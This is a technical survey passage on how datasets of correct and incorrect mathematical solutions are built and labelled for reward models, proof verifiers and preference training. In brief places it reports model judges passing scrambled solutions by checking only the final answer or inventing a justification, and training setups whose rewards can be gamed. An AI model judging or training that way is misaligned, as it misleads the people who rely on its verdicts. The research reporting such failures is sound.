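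In another simulation, Lightman and colleagues tested whether solutions with right answers but wrong reasoning affect training. They trained small reward models on the same solutions, labeled either by a final-answer check, by a large model's verdict on the whole solution, or by its verdicts on the steps. Step labels worked best. The large model's whole-solution verdicts also beat the final-answer check, which the researchers attribute to its better handling of right answers with wrong reasoning.

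Human labels contain mistakes of their own. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong.

### Step labels from continuations

Human labelling is expensive, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced it with an estimate. A model called the completer takes a solution up to the step in question and finishes it N times. If k of the continuations reach the reference answer, the step's two possible labels are

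soft label = k/N

hard label = 1 if k ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise

Nobody examines the step. The label measures whether the step can still lead to the right answer, which a wrong step sometimes can.

Suppose the completer continues eight times from step 1 of the flawed solution above, x = 3. Six continuations solve correctly for y, get −4 and answer −12. One repeats the sign error and answers 12. One substitutes x = 3 into the first equation, finds that it fails, starts again and also answers 12. The soft label is 2/8 = 0.25 and the hard label is 1, so under hard labels this wrong step counts as good. Step 2 has an even higher soft label, close to 1, because nearly every continuation from x = 3 and y = 4 will answer 12.

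More continuations can make hard labels worse. If each continuation from a wrong step has a chance c of reaching the right answer, the step gets a good hard label with probability

1 − (1 − c)^N

With c = 10%, this is 34% for four continuations, 57% for eight and 81% for sixteen. *Math-Shepherd* compared hard labels with manual labels on 160 steps from GSM8K. With four continuations, 86% of the hard labels were right. Accuracy fell with more continuations, and the paper suggests false positives as the reason.

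The opposite error happens when the completer is too weak for the problem. A correct step may then have c = 10%, the same as the wrong step, so the estimate doesn't separate the two. All eight continuations from the correct step fail 43% of the time, which gives it a bad label.

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduced the number of continuations the method needs by using a binary search for the first error. If any continuation from the middle of a solution succeeds, the search moves to the second half. Otherwise, it moves to the first. With eight continuations per test, a 16-step solution takes about 32 continuations instead of 128. However, a single continuation that succeeds by luck can send the search into the wrong half.

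### Step labels from model judges

A language model can also judge the steps directly. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on labels from all three sources. They tested the models on ProcessBench, where the score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy at locating the first error in flawed solutions and its accuracy at accepting sound ones. In a second test, the reward model picked one of eight solutions and was scored only on whether that solution's final answer was correct.

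| Source of training labels | Training examples | ProcessBench score | Accuracy of the pick from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels gave the best error detection with the least data. The order reverses in the last column, but the differences there are small, and a simple majority vote beat all three at 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues point out that this second test does not penalize a reward model for accepting flawed solutions with right answers.

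They also tested reward models on those solutions alone. A model trained on the Math-Shepherd data found the error in 3.8% of them, compared with 38.2% for a model trained on PRM800K. The worked example suggests why labelling steps by their continuations does so badly here. When a solution is about to reach the right answer, its last steps will get good labels whether or not they are sound.

Zhang and colleagues improved the labels by keeping only solutions where the continuations and the judge gave the same location for the error. Training on the remaining data, about 40% of the total, worked about as well as training on all of it with the judge's labels. Their two final models, trained on data filtered this way, found 53.9% and 58.1% of the errors in solutions with correct final answers.

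Later work has tried to improve each source of step labels. *SCAN* (2025) reduces the noise in continuation labels. *StepWiser* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a judge that reasons about each step, though its labels still derive from final answers. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes step labels from Lean, where a sound step can fail because of a lemma's name. Direct supervision of steps still helps. In a September 2026 comparison on ProcessBench, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that one of Zhang and colleagues' models scored best and that a model trained on pseudo-labels scored very low.

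General reasoning models had by then become strong judges. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 on ProcessBench with only a prompt, against 78.3 for their best reward model. But a judge can also check the final answer instead of the reasoning. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) describes a judge that was given a solution with its steps scrambled, solved the problem itself, confirmed the final answer and passed the solution. Another judge identified the wrong order but made up a justification for it and gave full marks.

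Showing the judge the reference answer doesn't solve this. Yeadon and colleagues gave eight model judges the correct answer, with a warning that a correct answer does not imply sound reasoning. The judges then caught 30 percentage points more of the wrong-answer solutions. They caught no more of the right-answer solutions with a false step. (The estimate was a fall of 8 points, with a margin of error that includes zero.)

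The researchers then changed the reference answers but not the solutions. When the new reference answer matched a flawed solution's wrong answer, the share of these solutions that seven judges flagged fell by 66 percentage points. When it contradicted a sound solution, the share flagged rose by 58 points, and in 83% of the new cases the judges blamed a step inside the reasoning. A wrong reference answer can therefore produce wrong step labels that look like the result of careful reading. This is a practical danger, because the researchers found faulty reference answers for 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed closely.

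Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared 37 models as solvers and judges. Better solvers were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own model family, and judges from other families gave larger improvements. The study defined correctness by the final answer, so it does not show whether the same bias applies to solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning.

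### Proofs, which have no answer to compare

A problem that asks for a proof usually states the conclusion, so a grader has to read the argument unless someone translates it into Lean. The grader often uses a reference proof or a marking scheme. A reference proof shows one valid approach. A marking scheme assigns points to intermediate results, so a dataset that needs a yes-or-no label must also set a pass mark.

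One example is the claim that n² + n is even for every whole number n. The reference proof might treat even and odd n separately, with one mark for each case. A solver who writes n² + n = n(n + 1), and observes that one of two consecutive numbers is even, has a complete proof that is not in the marking scheme. A second solver proves the even case and correctly says the odd case is similar, leaving a gap that a competent reader can fill. A third checks n = 1, 2 and 3 and claims to have proved the result, but has not shown it for any other number. Graders must decide which gaps are routine, and their standards can differ.

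Official solutions supply valid proofs, but realistic invalid ones are harder to find. The Open Proof Corpus, released in 2025, uses proofs that language models wrote and people labelled. Training a verifier such as DeepSeekMath-V2 to identify issues in proofs requires large numbers of both valid and invalid examples.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, built 20,904 labelled examples with much less human work. They started from olympiad and Putnam problems (the Putnam is a North American university competition) and had four language models produce proofs in several ways:

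- A model writes its own proof, which may skip cases or cite a lemma that does not exist.
- A model rewrites a reference proof, usually correctly but sometimes with a new local flaw.
- A model fills in key steps that the researchers have removed from a reference proof. The resulting errors are subtle and resemble human ones.
- A model changes the wording or language of an existing proof while preserving its content, including any errors.

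Three models then judged each proof five times in total, and the researchers kept it only if all five verdicts agreed. People checked samples from each combination of problem source, writing method and writing model. If agreement fell below a threshold, which rose from 75% to 90% over three rounds, the researchers discarded the whole combination. They accepted 18 of the 30 combinations they audited. This took under 100 hours, compared with an estimated 1,200 to label everything by hand.

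Human judgments matched 94.3% of the labels in the accepted combinations, so roughly one label in eighteen was wrong by that standard. Requiring the judges to agree does not remove errors that all of them miss, and it tends to remove proofs that are hard to judge. The three judges also wrote many of the proofs, which is a risk given Lu and colleagues' findings. The largest verifier trained on this data was 82.4% accurate on a separate human-labeled test set, which kept the proofs the judges had disagreed on. The same model scored 72.5% before training, and the best of the three judges that Yang and colleagues tested on this set scored 74.6%.

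The training reward depended only on whether the verifier's final verdict was right, so a flawed analysis could earn a reward, just as a flawed solution can when only its answer is checked. With two possible verdicts, a guess is right about half the time, and incoherent analyses sometimes earned a reward. Yang and colleagues added another language model to reject analyses with repetition or abrupt conclusions, but it did not check the mathematics.

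### OSVerify: proposing errors and validating them

In practice, a proof verifier may have to find a few valid proofs among many invalid ones. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) designed OSVerify for this case in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. They limit the share of valid proofs it may wrongly reject, then measure how many invalid proofs it rejects within that limit. Human experts review the proofs it accepts.

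The researchers used three test sets.

| Test set | Valid | Invalid | Origin of the solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 50 | 58 | Valid: official solutions to Putnam problems. Invalid: written by language models |
| FirstProof-Eval | 35 | 59 | 17 by people, 39 by GPT and Gemini models, 38 released by OpenAI, UCLA and other groups |
| Hard2Verify | 37 | 163 | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro |

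GPT-5.5 selected the invalid proofs in Putnam100 by comparing model-written solutions with the official ones, and human experts confirmed each selection. All the valid proofs are official solutions and all the invalid ones come from language models, so a verifier could score well by recognising the style rather than checking the mathematics. FirstProof-Eval covers 20 research-level problems, and people assigned all its labels.

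OSVerify separates finding possible errors from checking them, because searching a long proof for an error is harder than checking whether a specific alleged error is real. The proposer examines the whole proof, then each half, and may split each half again, which gives up to seven pieces including the whole proof. For each piece, a language model is given the full problem and proof, focuses on that piece, and lists possible errors. The validator takes one proposed error at a time and classifies it 16 times, each time as not real, minor or substantial.

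The proof's score is the highest share of "substantial" votes that any proposed error receives. If three proposed errors get 2, 5 and 13 votes out of 16, the score is 13/16, or 0.81. OSVerify rejects the proof if the score reaches a chosen threshold. Because one confirmed error is enough to reject a proof, the proposer can raise many false alarms as long as the validator dismisses them.

Nie and colleagues also trained the validator with GRPO, on 1,687 proposed errors. None of the 903 errors proposed in valid proofs can be substantial, so all of them are negative examples. Errors proposed in invalid proofs are harder to label, because a proposed error can be false even though the proof is wrong somewhere else. For these proofs, the researchers gave the proposer and an untrained validator the reference answer, and a grading guideline where one existed. They kept as positive examples the 784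 proposed errors that the validator voted substantial at least three times out of five, and discarded the rest. They gave the validator no reference during training.

This check of individual errors helped. Without it, the trained validator's rejection rate on Putnam100 fell from 89.6% to 84.8%, with smaller drops elsewhere. But every negative example comes from a valid proof and every positive one from an invalid proof, so a validator could get the labels right by judging the proof as a whole and ignoring the proposed error. Negative examples from invalid proofs would prevent this, but the procedure discards them.

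The table shows the share of invalid proofs the verifier rejects when it is allowed to wrongly reject at most 5% of valid ones. All four methods use the open model gpt-oss-120b, which Nie and colleagues chose because it is too weak to solve many of the problems reliably.

| Method | Putnam100 | FirstProof-Eval | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judgment of the whole proof | 0% | 0% | 54.4% |
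| Vote over 16 such judgments | 38.4% | 35.9% | 69.2% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 58.0% | 84.7% |
| OSVerify with trained validator | 89.6% | 62.3% | 83.2% |

The zeros mean that a single judgment rejected too many valid proofs to meet the limit. Extra computation does not explain OSVerify's advantage, because at about 128,000 tokens per proof on Putnam100, voting reached 41.4% and OSVerify reached 86.2%. Training the validator added 19 points on Putnam100, 4 on FirstProof-Eval and none on Hard2Verify. The training data included other Putnam solutions, so some of the Putnam100 gain may come from familiarity with the source, or from the difference in style between official and model-written proofs.

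The sets contain so few valid proofs that the 5% limit permits two wrong rejections on Putnam100 and one on each of the other sets. The researchers also used the test sets to choose the table's thresholds. In a fairer trial, they set the threshold using 100 valid solutions to other Putnam problems. The untrained version of OSVerify then rejected 45 of the 58 invalid proofs (78%) and 2 of the 50 valid ones, while voting could meet the limit only by accepting every proof.

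Even good rejection rates leave experts with much to read when valid proofs are rare. Let p be the share of proofs that are valid, t the share of invalid proofs that the verifier rejects, and f the share of valid proofs that it wrongly rejects. For each valid proof that gets through, experts must review on average

1 + (1 − p)(1 − t) / (p(1 − f))

proofs. With p = 5%, f = 5% and the rates for FirstProof-Eval, this is 13.8 proofs for voting, 9.4 for OSVerify and 8.5 with the trained validator. In the last case, about 88% of the accepted proofs are still invalid.

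Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify with stronger models on 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI and found mistakes in all 11, which human experts confirmed. The main conclusions still held after revision. A strict grader would label all 11 original preprints invalid, while a grader who allows repairs could label them valid.

### What five changed labels say about experts

Hard2Verify has 1,860 step labels from PhD-level mathematicians. Nie and colleagues counted a solution as valid if every step was labeled correct, which gave 42 valid solutions. When they re-examined the set, they relabeled five of the 42 as invalid, and a human expert independently confirmed the changes.

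One of the five concerns a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. The solution includes the false claim that every interior cut must then run all the way across. A counterexample is a square cut into a top and a bottom half, with only the bottom half then cut vertically. The vertical cut stops at the middle of the square. Its upper end is a corner of the two lower rectangles but lies partway along the side of the upper one, so no three rectangles share a corner. The rest of the proof depends on the false claim, and a reader who finds it plausible may not think to draw this picture.

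Three of the others also contain a false step, such as an appeal to a theorem that does not exist. The fifth omits half of the argument, the proof of the upper bound, which takes more than a page in the official solution. Labels on individual steps can easily miss an omission like this, because every step that is present may be correct. A dataset of step labels therefore needs a separate judgment of whether the proof is complete.

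The five invalid solutions are 12% of the 42 labelled valid, and the true error rate could be higher because a second reading can also miss errors. Such wrong labels distort measurements of verifiers that are more accurate than the labels. A perfect verifier would have rejected all five, which would have put it over even a 10% limit on wrong rejections. Wrong labels of this kind would also damage OSVerify's training data, because when an invalid proof is labelled valid, every real error found in it becomes a negative example.

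Experts agree more often on whether a solution is flawed than on where the flaw is. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a physics solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. In ProcessBench, the first three annotators all agreed on 80% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions and 48% of the flawed ones. These figures exclude the solutions that Zheng and colleagues discarded for lack of agreement.

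## Incorrect solutions: how they are obtained and what training on them adds

Dataset builders need incorrect solutions for preference pairs and reward-model data, and some assurance that these solutions are incorrect. Suppose a coat costs £80 after a 20% discount, and the question asks for its original price. The correct solution is 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100. A common mistake is to add 20% to the sale price, which gives 80 × 1.2 = 96. Builders can obtain incorrect solutions in four ways.

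| Source | Example | Evidence that it is wrong | How it can be correct anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's own failed attempt | The model answers 96 | The answer checker rejects it | The checker misses an equivalent form, or the reference answer is wrong |
| An edit to a correct solution | 80 ÷ 0.8 becomes 80 ÷ 0.2 | None, unless someone checks the result | The edit keeps the value, as in 80 × 1.25 |
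| A solution written to order | A prompt asks for a solution that adds the discount back | The instruction, and an answer check if the solution reaches an answer | The model ignores the instruction, or makes the mistake and then corrects it |
| A model trained to write errors | The model argues fluently for 96 | The training reward, and an answer check on each output | As for failed attempts, except that training can reward the model for finding such cases |

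### Failed attempts

A solution with a wrong answer must contain an error, so failed attempts are a good source of incorrect solutions as long as the answer checker and the reference answer are right. If either is wrong, Xin points out, training penalises the policy for correct behaviour.

Solutions may very often be labelled incorrect because the reference answer is wrong or the evaluation fails to parse a correct answer. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected a small open model's solutions to problems from OpenMathReasoning, a large mathematics dataset, and labelled each by whether its answer matched the reference. They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort the "incorrect" solutions by type of error. It attributed 2,599 of 3,660 (71%) to these evaluation faults. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it attributed 2,024 of 8,697 (23%) to them.

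One model made all these judgments, and it may accept fluent solutions too readily. But even if half of its 2,599 verdicts were wrong, about a third of the supposedly incorrect mathematics solutions would be correct. TinyV reports a similar share, 38.5%, for rejected Big-Math attempts.

Some dataset builders also select among failed attempts. *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (2025) scores each attempt on six scales, partly by aligning its steps with those of a reference solution. This separates attempts with a sound structure but a wrong number from those that reach the right number through invalid reasoning. A valid solution could score badly on this alignment if it uses a different method from the reference.

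### Edits and errors written to order

When dataset builders edit a solution, they know exactly where the change is. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) used this in RISE, a method described in *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*. They found that slips within a step, such as miscalculations and wrong substitutions, made up about 75% of the errors of one small model, Qwen2-7B. RISE takes a correct solution written by the model and prompts the same model to replace, swap or delete about ten tokens in each step. The prompt names the kind of edit. Each altered step forms a preference pair with the original.

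RISE does not check that the altered step is wrong. Xu and colleagues argue that changing any number or symbol will break a derivation, and their only filter limits how much the text changes. An edit from 80 ÷ 0.8 to 80 × 1.25 would pass, although both expressions equal 100. The original step can also be wrong. In the solution with two cancelling sign errors, changing 8 − 2 to 2 − 8 corrects the first step, so the wrong step would be the preferred one in the pair.

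Lean can recompile an altered proof to check whether it is still correct, and a constraint checker can do the same for an altered puzzle grid. Informal mathematics has no equivalent checker, and a program can recompute only the simple arithmetic in it.

Nearly identical pairs also cause a problem for DPO. The two steps share most of their tokens, so making the altered step less likely tends to make the original less likely too. The loss can still fall because it depends only on the gap between their likelihoods. RISE therefore adds a term that raises the probability of the correct text whenever it drops below its starting value.

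After training on about 4,500 examples, Qwen2-7B improved from 85.4% to 88.4% on GSM8K and from 52.2% to 59.9% on MATH. The training also included ordinary pairs of correct and failed solutions, so the edits may not account for all of the improvement. The 72-billion-parameter version gained only about one point on each benchmark, and its score on the 2024 AIME stayed at 4 of 30 problems. Xu and colleagues suggest that small slips are not the reason it fails on problems that hard.

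A prompt can also ask for a complete solution with a specified error. RISE comes close to this, but a model writing a whole solution has more opportunity to make the wrong kind of error. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (Di, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a conflict between good reasoning, which leads a model towards the correct answer, and the task, which requires an incorrect one. The model might correct itself halfway through, or make a mistake so crude that no real attempt would contain it. Checking the final answer can remove solutions the model has corrected, but not those with crude mistakes.

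### Plausible errors and surface shortcuts

A plausible incorrect solution has the layout, length and style of a correct one, so finding the error requires reading the mathematics. Tian and colleagues give an example in which a graph shows that a driver covered 160 miles in five hours, an average of 32 miles per hour. The incorrect solution uses 40 miles for each line on the graph's scale instead of 20, which gives 320 miles and 64 miles per hour. All the later steps are consistent with this misreading, including a check that gives the same total by adding up the distances for each hour.

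If the correct and incorrect solutions in a dataset differ in form, a reward model can separate them without using the mathematics. For example, if people wrote all the correct solutions and a language model wrote all the incorrect ones, a reward model that has learned only to recognise human style will get every pair right. It will be useless for ranking a policy's attempts, however, because no human wrote any of them. Differences in length or a missing box around the final answer can cause the same problem.

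The reward-model dataset for *AceMath* (2024), a family of mathematics models, began with about 350,000 problems and used GPT-4o-mini's answers as the reference answers. Fourteen language models each wrote four solutions per problem, almost 20 million in total, and an answer checker labelled them. After selection and some additions, the dataset had 356,000 problems with six solutions each, about 2.1 million solutions in all.

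Because fourteen models wrote the solutions, no single style marks a solution as correct or incorrect with certainty. Style can still be a clue to correctness, since the models range from Llama 2 7B to a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the weaker ones presumably wrote more of the incorrect solutions.

*AceMath* deliberately avoided plausible errors when selecting incorrect solutions, because these are more likely to be correct solutions that the checker wrongly rejected. It ranked all the candidates with an existing reward model, then drew the incorrect solutions from the 14 lowest-rated ones for each problem and the correct solutions from the 14 highest-rated. Suppose, for example, that a checker has rejected 1,000 solutions, of which 100 are actually correct, and that the reward model gives a high rating to 80% of the correct ones and 20% of the incorrect ones. The highly rated group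 then contains 80 correct and 180 incorrect solutions, so 31% of the group is mislabelled. In the low-rated group, the figure is 20 out of 740, or 3%. In *AceMath*'s tests, choosing by rating gave slightly better results than choosing at random (67.4% against 67.1%).

Two benchmarks show how much a difference in style between correct and incorrect solutions can matter. In RewardBench's mathematics section, a reward model chooses between a correct solution written by a person and an incorrect one written by GPT-4. RewardMATH uses the same problems, but GPT-4 has rewritten the correct solution, and there are nine incorrect ones, all from language models. Some drop in accuracy is inevitable with ten options instead of two. If a model prefers the correct solution to each incorrect one with probability a, and the comparisons are independent, it ranks the correct solution first with probability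 a⁹. The table compares this prediction with the accuracies *AceMath* reports.

| Reward model | RewardBench (one incorrect) | Predicted for nine | RewardMATH (nine incorrect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 98.7% | 88.9% | 20.5% |
| InternLM2-7B | 94.9% | 62.4% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 96.0% | 69.1% | 68.5% |
| AceMath-72B-RM | 97.1% | 76.7% | 68.9% |

The first two models did far worse than the number of alternatives would predict, while the last two came fairly close to that prediction. The prediction, a⁹, makes the crude assumption that the nine comparisons are independent. They share one correct solution, which should make winning all of them more likely than a⁹. The human solutions in RewardBench are shorter and less detailed than the machine-written ones, so the first two models may have relied on this difference. RewardMATH also has different incorrect solutions, which could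 account for part of the drop.

Dataset builders can test their pairs for such shortcuts before training on them. The most direct test is to train a small classifier only on surface features, such as length, number of lines, whether the answer is boxed and how often words like "wait" appear, and then test it on pairs from new problems. If it picks the correct solution 80% of the time, a reward model can do as well without any mathematics. Some surface difference may be unavoidable, since a model often writes more when it has difficulty with a problem. Matching the two solutions in each pair by length and author removes much of this difference.

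Another test, in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), had a small reward model choose the best of 16 solutions, with and without the question. A single solution from the model that generated them was correct 64.4% of the time, averaged over four benchmarks. The reward model's choices were correct 66.5% of the time with the question and 66.1% without it.

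Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent. However, solutions usually repeat the important numbers from the question, so a reader could often check a solution without seeing the question. In another experiment, changing the numbers in the question altered the scores more than removing the question did, which suggests that the reward model compares the solution with the question when it can. The result of removing the question is most worrying for errors like the misread graph, which cannot be detected from the solution alone.

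### A model trained to write convincing errors

Di and colleagues tried to get plausible errors in large numbers by reversing the usual reward. They first trained a reward model on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. They then used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write solutions that have a wrong answer but get a high score. For a solution in the required format, let s_RM be the reward model's score and s_CoT a language model's rating of how relevant, consistent and well written the reasoning is, both scaled from 0 to 1. The reward is

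1 + λ_r s_RM + λ_c s_CoT if the answer is wrong

λ_c s_CoT if the answer is right

and −1 if the format is invalid. The weights λ_r and λ_c are constants. If λ_c is below 1, even the least convincing wrong solution earns more than the best correct one.

The format condition requires, among other things, a real derivation and a non-empty box after the reasoning. Without it, the model could earn the reward for a wrong answer by leaving out the box. Reversing the reward also lets the model exploit the checker's false negatives, because a correct solution that the checker rejects is convincing but counts as wrong. The training problems came from DAPO, whose integer answers leave little room for unrecognised equivalent forms, but a wrong reference answer would also make the checker reject correct solutions.

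To use the errors, Di and colleagues paired them with correct solutions from the model they wanted to improve, and trained that model with DPO. They compared this with several alternatives, all starting from a model that had already had reinforcement learning. The averages below cover seven benchmarks, five of them in mathematics. (The published averages are lower because they divide the sum of the seven scores by eight.)

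| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| Then imitation of incorrect solutions | 43.3 | 36.4 | 26.8 |
| Then DPO with ordinary failed attempts | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| Then DPO with errors from a model trained using only a judge | 44.2 | 36.6 | 25.7 |
| Then DPO with errors from the reversed-reward model | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |

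The new errors were the only kind that improved all three models, but by just 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3 points. In their abstract, Di and colleagues claim an average improvement of 2.03%, which these results do not support. For the 7B model, the whole gain comes from ARC, a set of school-level multiple-choice science questions, where accuracy rose from 85.7% to 90.4%. Its average on the other six benchmarks fell slightly.

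An experiment on the 7B model without prior reinforcement learning gives better evidence that plausibility matters. The model averaged 33.3% on the mathematics benchmarks before DPO and 34.5% after DPO with the full method. When the researchers left the reward model's score out of the reward, training on the resulting errors lowered the average to 32.3%. When they removed the requirement that the answer be wrong, the average fell to 27.0%, because correct solutions could then appear on the rejected side of a pair.

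Even these pairs may give DPO a shortcut, because the preferred solutions come from the model being improved and the rejected ones from the error-writing model, so DPO can separate them by which model wrote them. "Plausible" here means plausible to the reward model that guided the training. That model picked the correct solution in 98.9% of 14,181 pairs, but in only 81.4% of pairs from MATH-500. A language model classified the errors in ordinary failed attempts as mostly faulty logic, and the new errors as mostly reliance on false facts, theorems or definitions. A policy trained on the new errors may learn to avoid false theorems without becoming better at noticing a missing case.

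Di and colleagues cite earlier evidence that near misses teach more than obvious errors. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, fine-tuned one copy of a model on correct answers to multiple-choice questions and another on incorrect answers. To answer a new question, they chose the option with the highest value of

log p⁺(answer | question) − log p⁻(answer | question)

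where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the two copies assign. On ARC, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 60.0% before training, 66.3% after training on correct answers, and 81.2% when the second copy was added.

Hamdan and Yuret then tested three kinds of incorrect answers. Near misses are other options from the same question, such as "salt water" for "Which substance is a compound?" Irrelevant answers come from different science questions, and unrelated ones, such as "is playing the piano", come from another benchmark. Near misses worked best, but even the unrelated answers, which contain no information about chemistry, brought accuracy to about 70%. This may be because subtracting the second copy's score cancels the model's general preference for common phrases.

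The method only ranks short answers, so its results are weak evidence about written mathematics. Part of the gain could also come from surface features. Hamdan and Yuret also improved results on HellaSwag from 83.2% to 96.3%, but people wrote the correct endings and a language model wrote the incorrect ones, so differences in style could explain some of that improvement.

### Imitating incorrect solutions

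DPO makes incorrect solutions less likely, as does reinforcement learning, which can train on failed attempts alone. Supervised fine-tuning on incorrect solutions makes them more likely, and several studies have found that this also helps. If imitating incorrect solutions improves a model, the benefit presumably comes from what they have in common with correct ones.

Tian and colleagues fine-tuned models on either correct or incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 53.5% on mathematics benchmarks with either set. On general reasoning benchmarks, it scored 66.2% after training on incorrect solutions and 51.4% after training on correct ones. The pattern was similar for the other models, except that the 14-billion-parameter model did clearly better in mathematics when trained on correct solutions.

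The researchers attribute the result to the variety of the errors. They found that the loss on incorrect solutions fell more gradually, which they take as a sign of less overfitting. The trained model was also less certain about its next token and explored more. They also developed a training method that gives more weight to examples whose loss has fallen least since the previous pass. For most of the training, the most heavily weighted examples were more often incorrect than correct.

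Their own classification suggests a different explanation. If 71% of the incorrect mathematics solutions were marked incorrect only because of a bad reference answer or a parsing failure, most of the training set was correct. It would also contain more answers in unusual forms, because a checker fails to match those, and that variety might help on benchmarks with other answer formats. Problem difficulty is another possible explanation, since failed attempts come disproportionately from hard problems.

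Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, ran a similar comparison in which mislabelling is less likely. A small model made 16 attempts at each of 3,000 DAPO problems, which have integer answers, producing 22,222 correct solutions and 25,778 incorrect ones. Across several models, mathematics accuracy after training on the incorrect solutions was 97.7% of the accuracy after training on the correct ones, and the improvement over the starting model was 94.7% as large.

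The models trained on incorrect solutions did more than memorise the wrong answers. One 4-billion-parameter model initially solved 13.1% of the training problems. After imitating only incorrect solutions to those problems, it solved 34.6%, compared with 36.4% after imitating correct ones.

Yu and colleagues propose that such training mainly teaches habits, such as breaking a problem into parts and sustaining a long derivation, which models apply to what they already know. In support, they trained each of two models on solutions to a few hundred problems that it could already solve at least seven times out of eight. Each model improved about as much as it did with 3,000 random problems. Part of the evidence also fits a simpler explanation, that models learn from the correct steps in incorrect solutions, since a solution with one bad step in twenty is still mostly correct mathematics. The experiments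 do not separate the effect of the habits from that of the correct steps.

This account can also explain why imitating incorrect solutions lowered scores in Di and colleagues' comparison. Their models had already been through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, so they had less to gain from learning how to write a long solution.

Adding incorrect solutions to the training data can help when correct ones are scarce. Yu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 512 correct solutions, and it averaged 20.4% on five mathematics benchmarks. Adding five times as many incorrect solutions raised the average to 26.4%. The benefit shrank as the number of correct solutions grew from 512 towards 5,120.

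The larger set had 3,072 solutions and the smaller had 512. The model went through each set 15 times, so it trained on 46,080 examples instead of 7,680. The gain may therefore come from the amount of training rather than from the errors themselves. A fair test would compare the mixture with 3,072 correct solutions. That comparison doesn't matter to a builder who has only 512 correct solutions, and for them the result suggests keeping the failed attempts.

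### Learning to recover from errors and to recognise them

Another approach puts the wrong and right attempts in a single example. Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, call this trajectory fusion. Each training text ends with a correct solution. Any incorrect attempts come before it, each followed by a fixed sentence that prompts reflection. The number of incorrect attempts is

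k = min(k_max, ⌊α r u⌋)

where r is the share of attempts that failed, u is the number of different wrong answers among them, and α and k_max are constants. If 8 of 16 attempts fail with four different answers, and α is 1, then r u = 0.5 × 4 = 2, so the text includes two incorrect attempts. If all eight give the same wrong answer, r u is only 0.5 and the text includes none.

Fusion raised the average score of Llama 3 8B on six benchmarks by 6.1 points with 15,000 problems and by about 3 points with 100,000, compared with training on the same correct solutions alone. A second model gained 3.0 and 2.1 points, respectively. The fused texts are longer than the correct solutions alone, so the amount of training again differs between the two.

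One of the experiments controls for the number of errors. With an average of 1.13 incorrect attempts per example, Llama 3 scored 43.2% on MATH when the attempts had different wrong answers and 40.7% when they shared the most common wrong answer. Raising the maximum above four errors per example brought no further improvement.

Fusion makes solutions longer because the model learns to reproduce the whole text, including the incorrect attempts. Its solutions to MATH problems grew from an average of 912 tokens to 1,173 as the maximum number of errors rose from one to four. A false negative, where a correct solution is marked incorrect, would be especially harmful here. The text would contain the correct solution, a statement that it needs correcting, and then the same answer in another form, which could teach a model to treat correct work as wrong.

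Incorrect solutions can also be used to train a model to judge correctness. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train models only to decide whether their own solutions were correct. The current model attempted a batch of problems, and an answer checker labelled its solutions. The researchers removed malformed solutions and problems with no correct attempt, then chose equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from a wide range of problems. They compared this training with ordinary RLVR on the same problems.

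| Model | Accuracy after training to solve | Accuracy after training to judge | Tokens per solution (solve / judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 / 1,227 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 / 1,936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 / 1,152 |

Models trained only to judge solutions solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them, and wrote much shorter solutions. They also judged another model's solutions more accurately. Training the smallest model to judge raised its accuracy on that task from 45.6% to 62.3%, while training it to solve problems raised its accuracy only to 46.0%.

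Chen and colleagues suggest that a model with better judgment spends less effort on pointless checks. But a model can judge a solution by solving the problem again and comparing the answers, and the reward would then reinforce correct solving as well. Judging also required more computation per update because the model had to write the solutions before assessing them. Both methods used incorrect solutions, so the comparison shows that models can learn from them in more than one way but doesn't measure how much those solutions contribute.

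## Formal proof: pairing proofs that compile with proofs that fail

Incorrect proofs are easy to make and label because Lean can recompile an edited proof, but the label doesn't show why a proof failed or how close it came to compiling.

### Tactics, goals and errors

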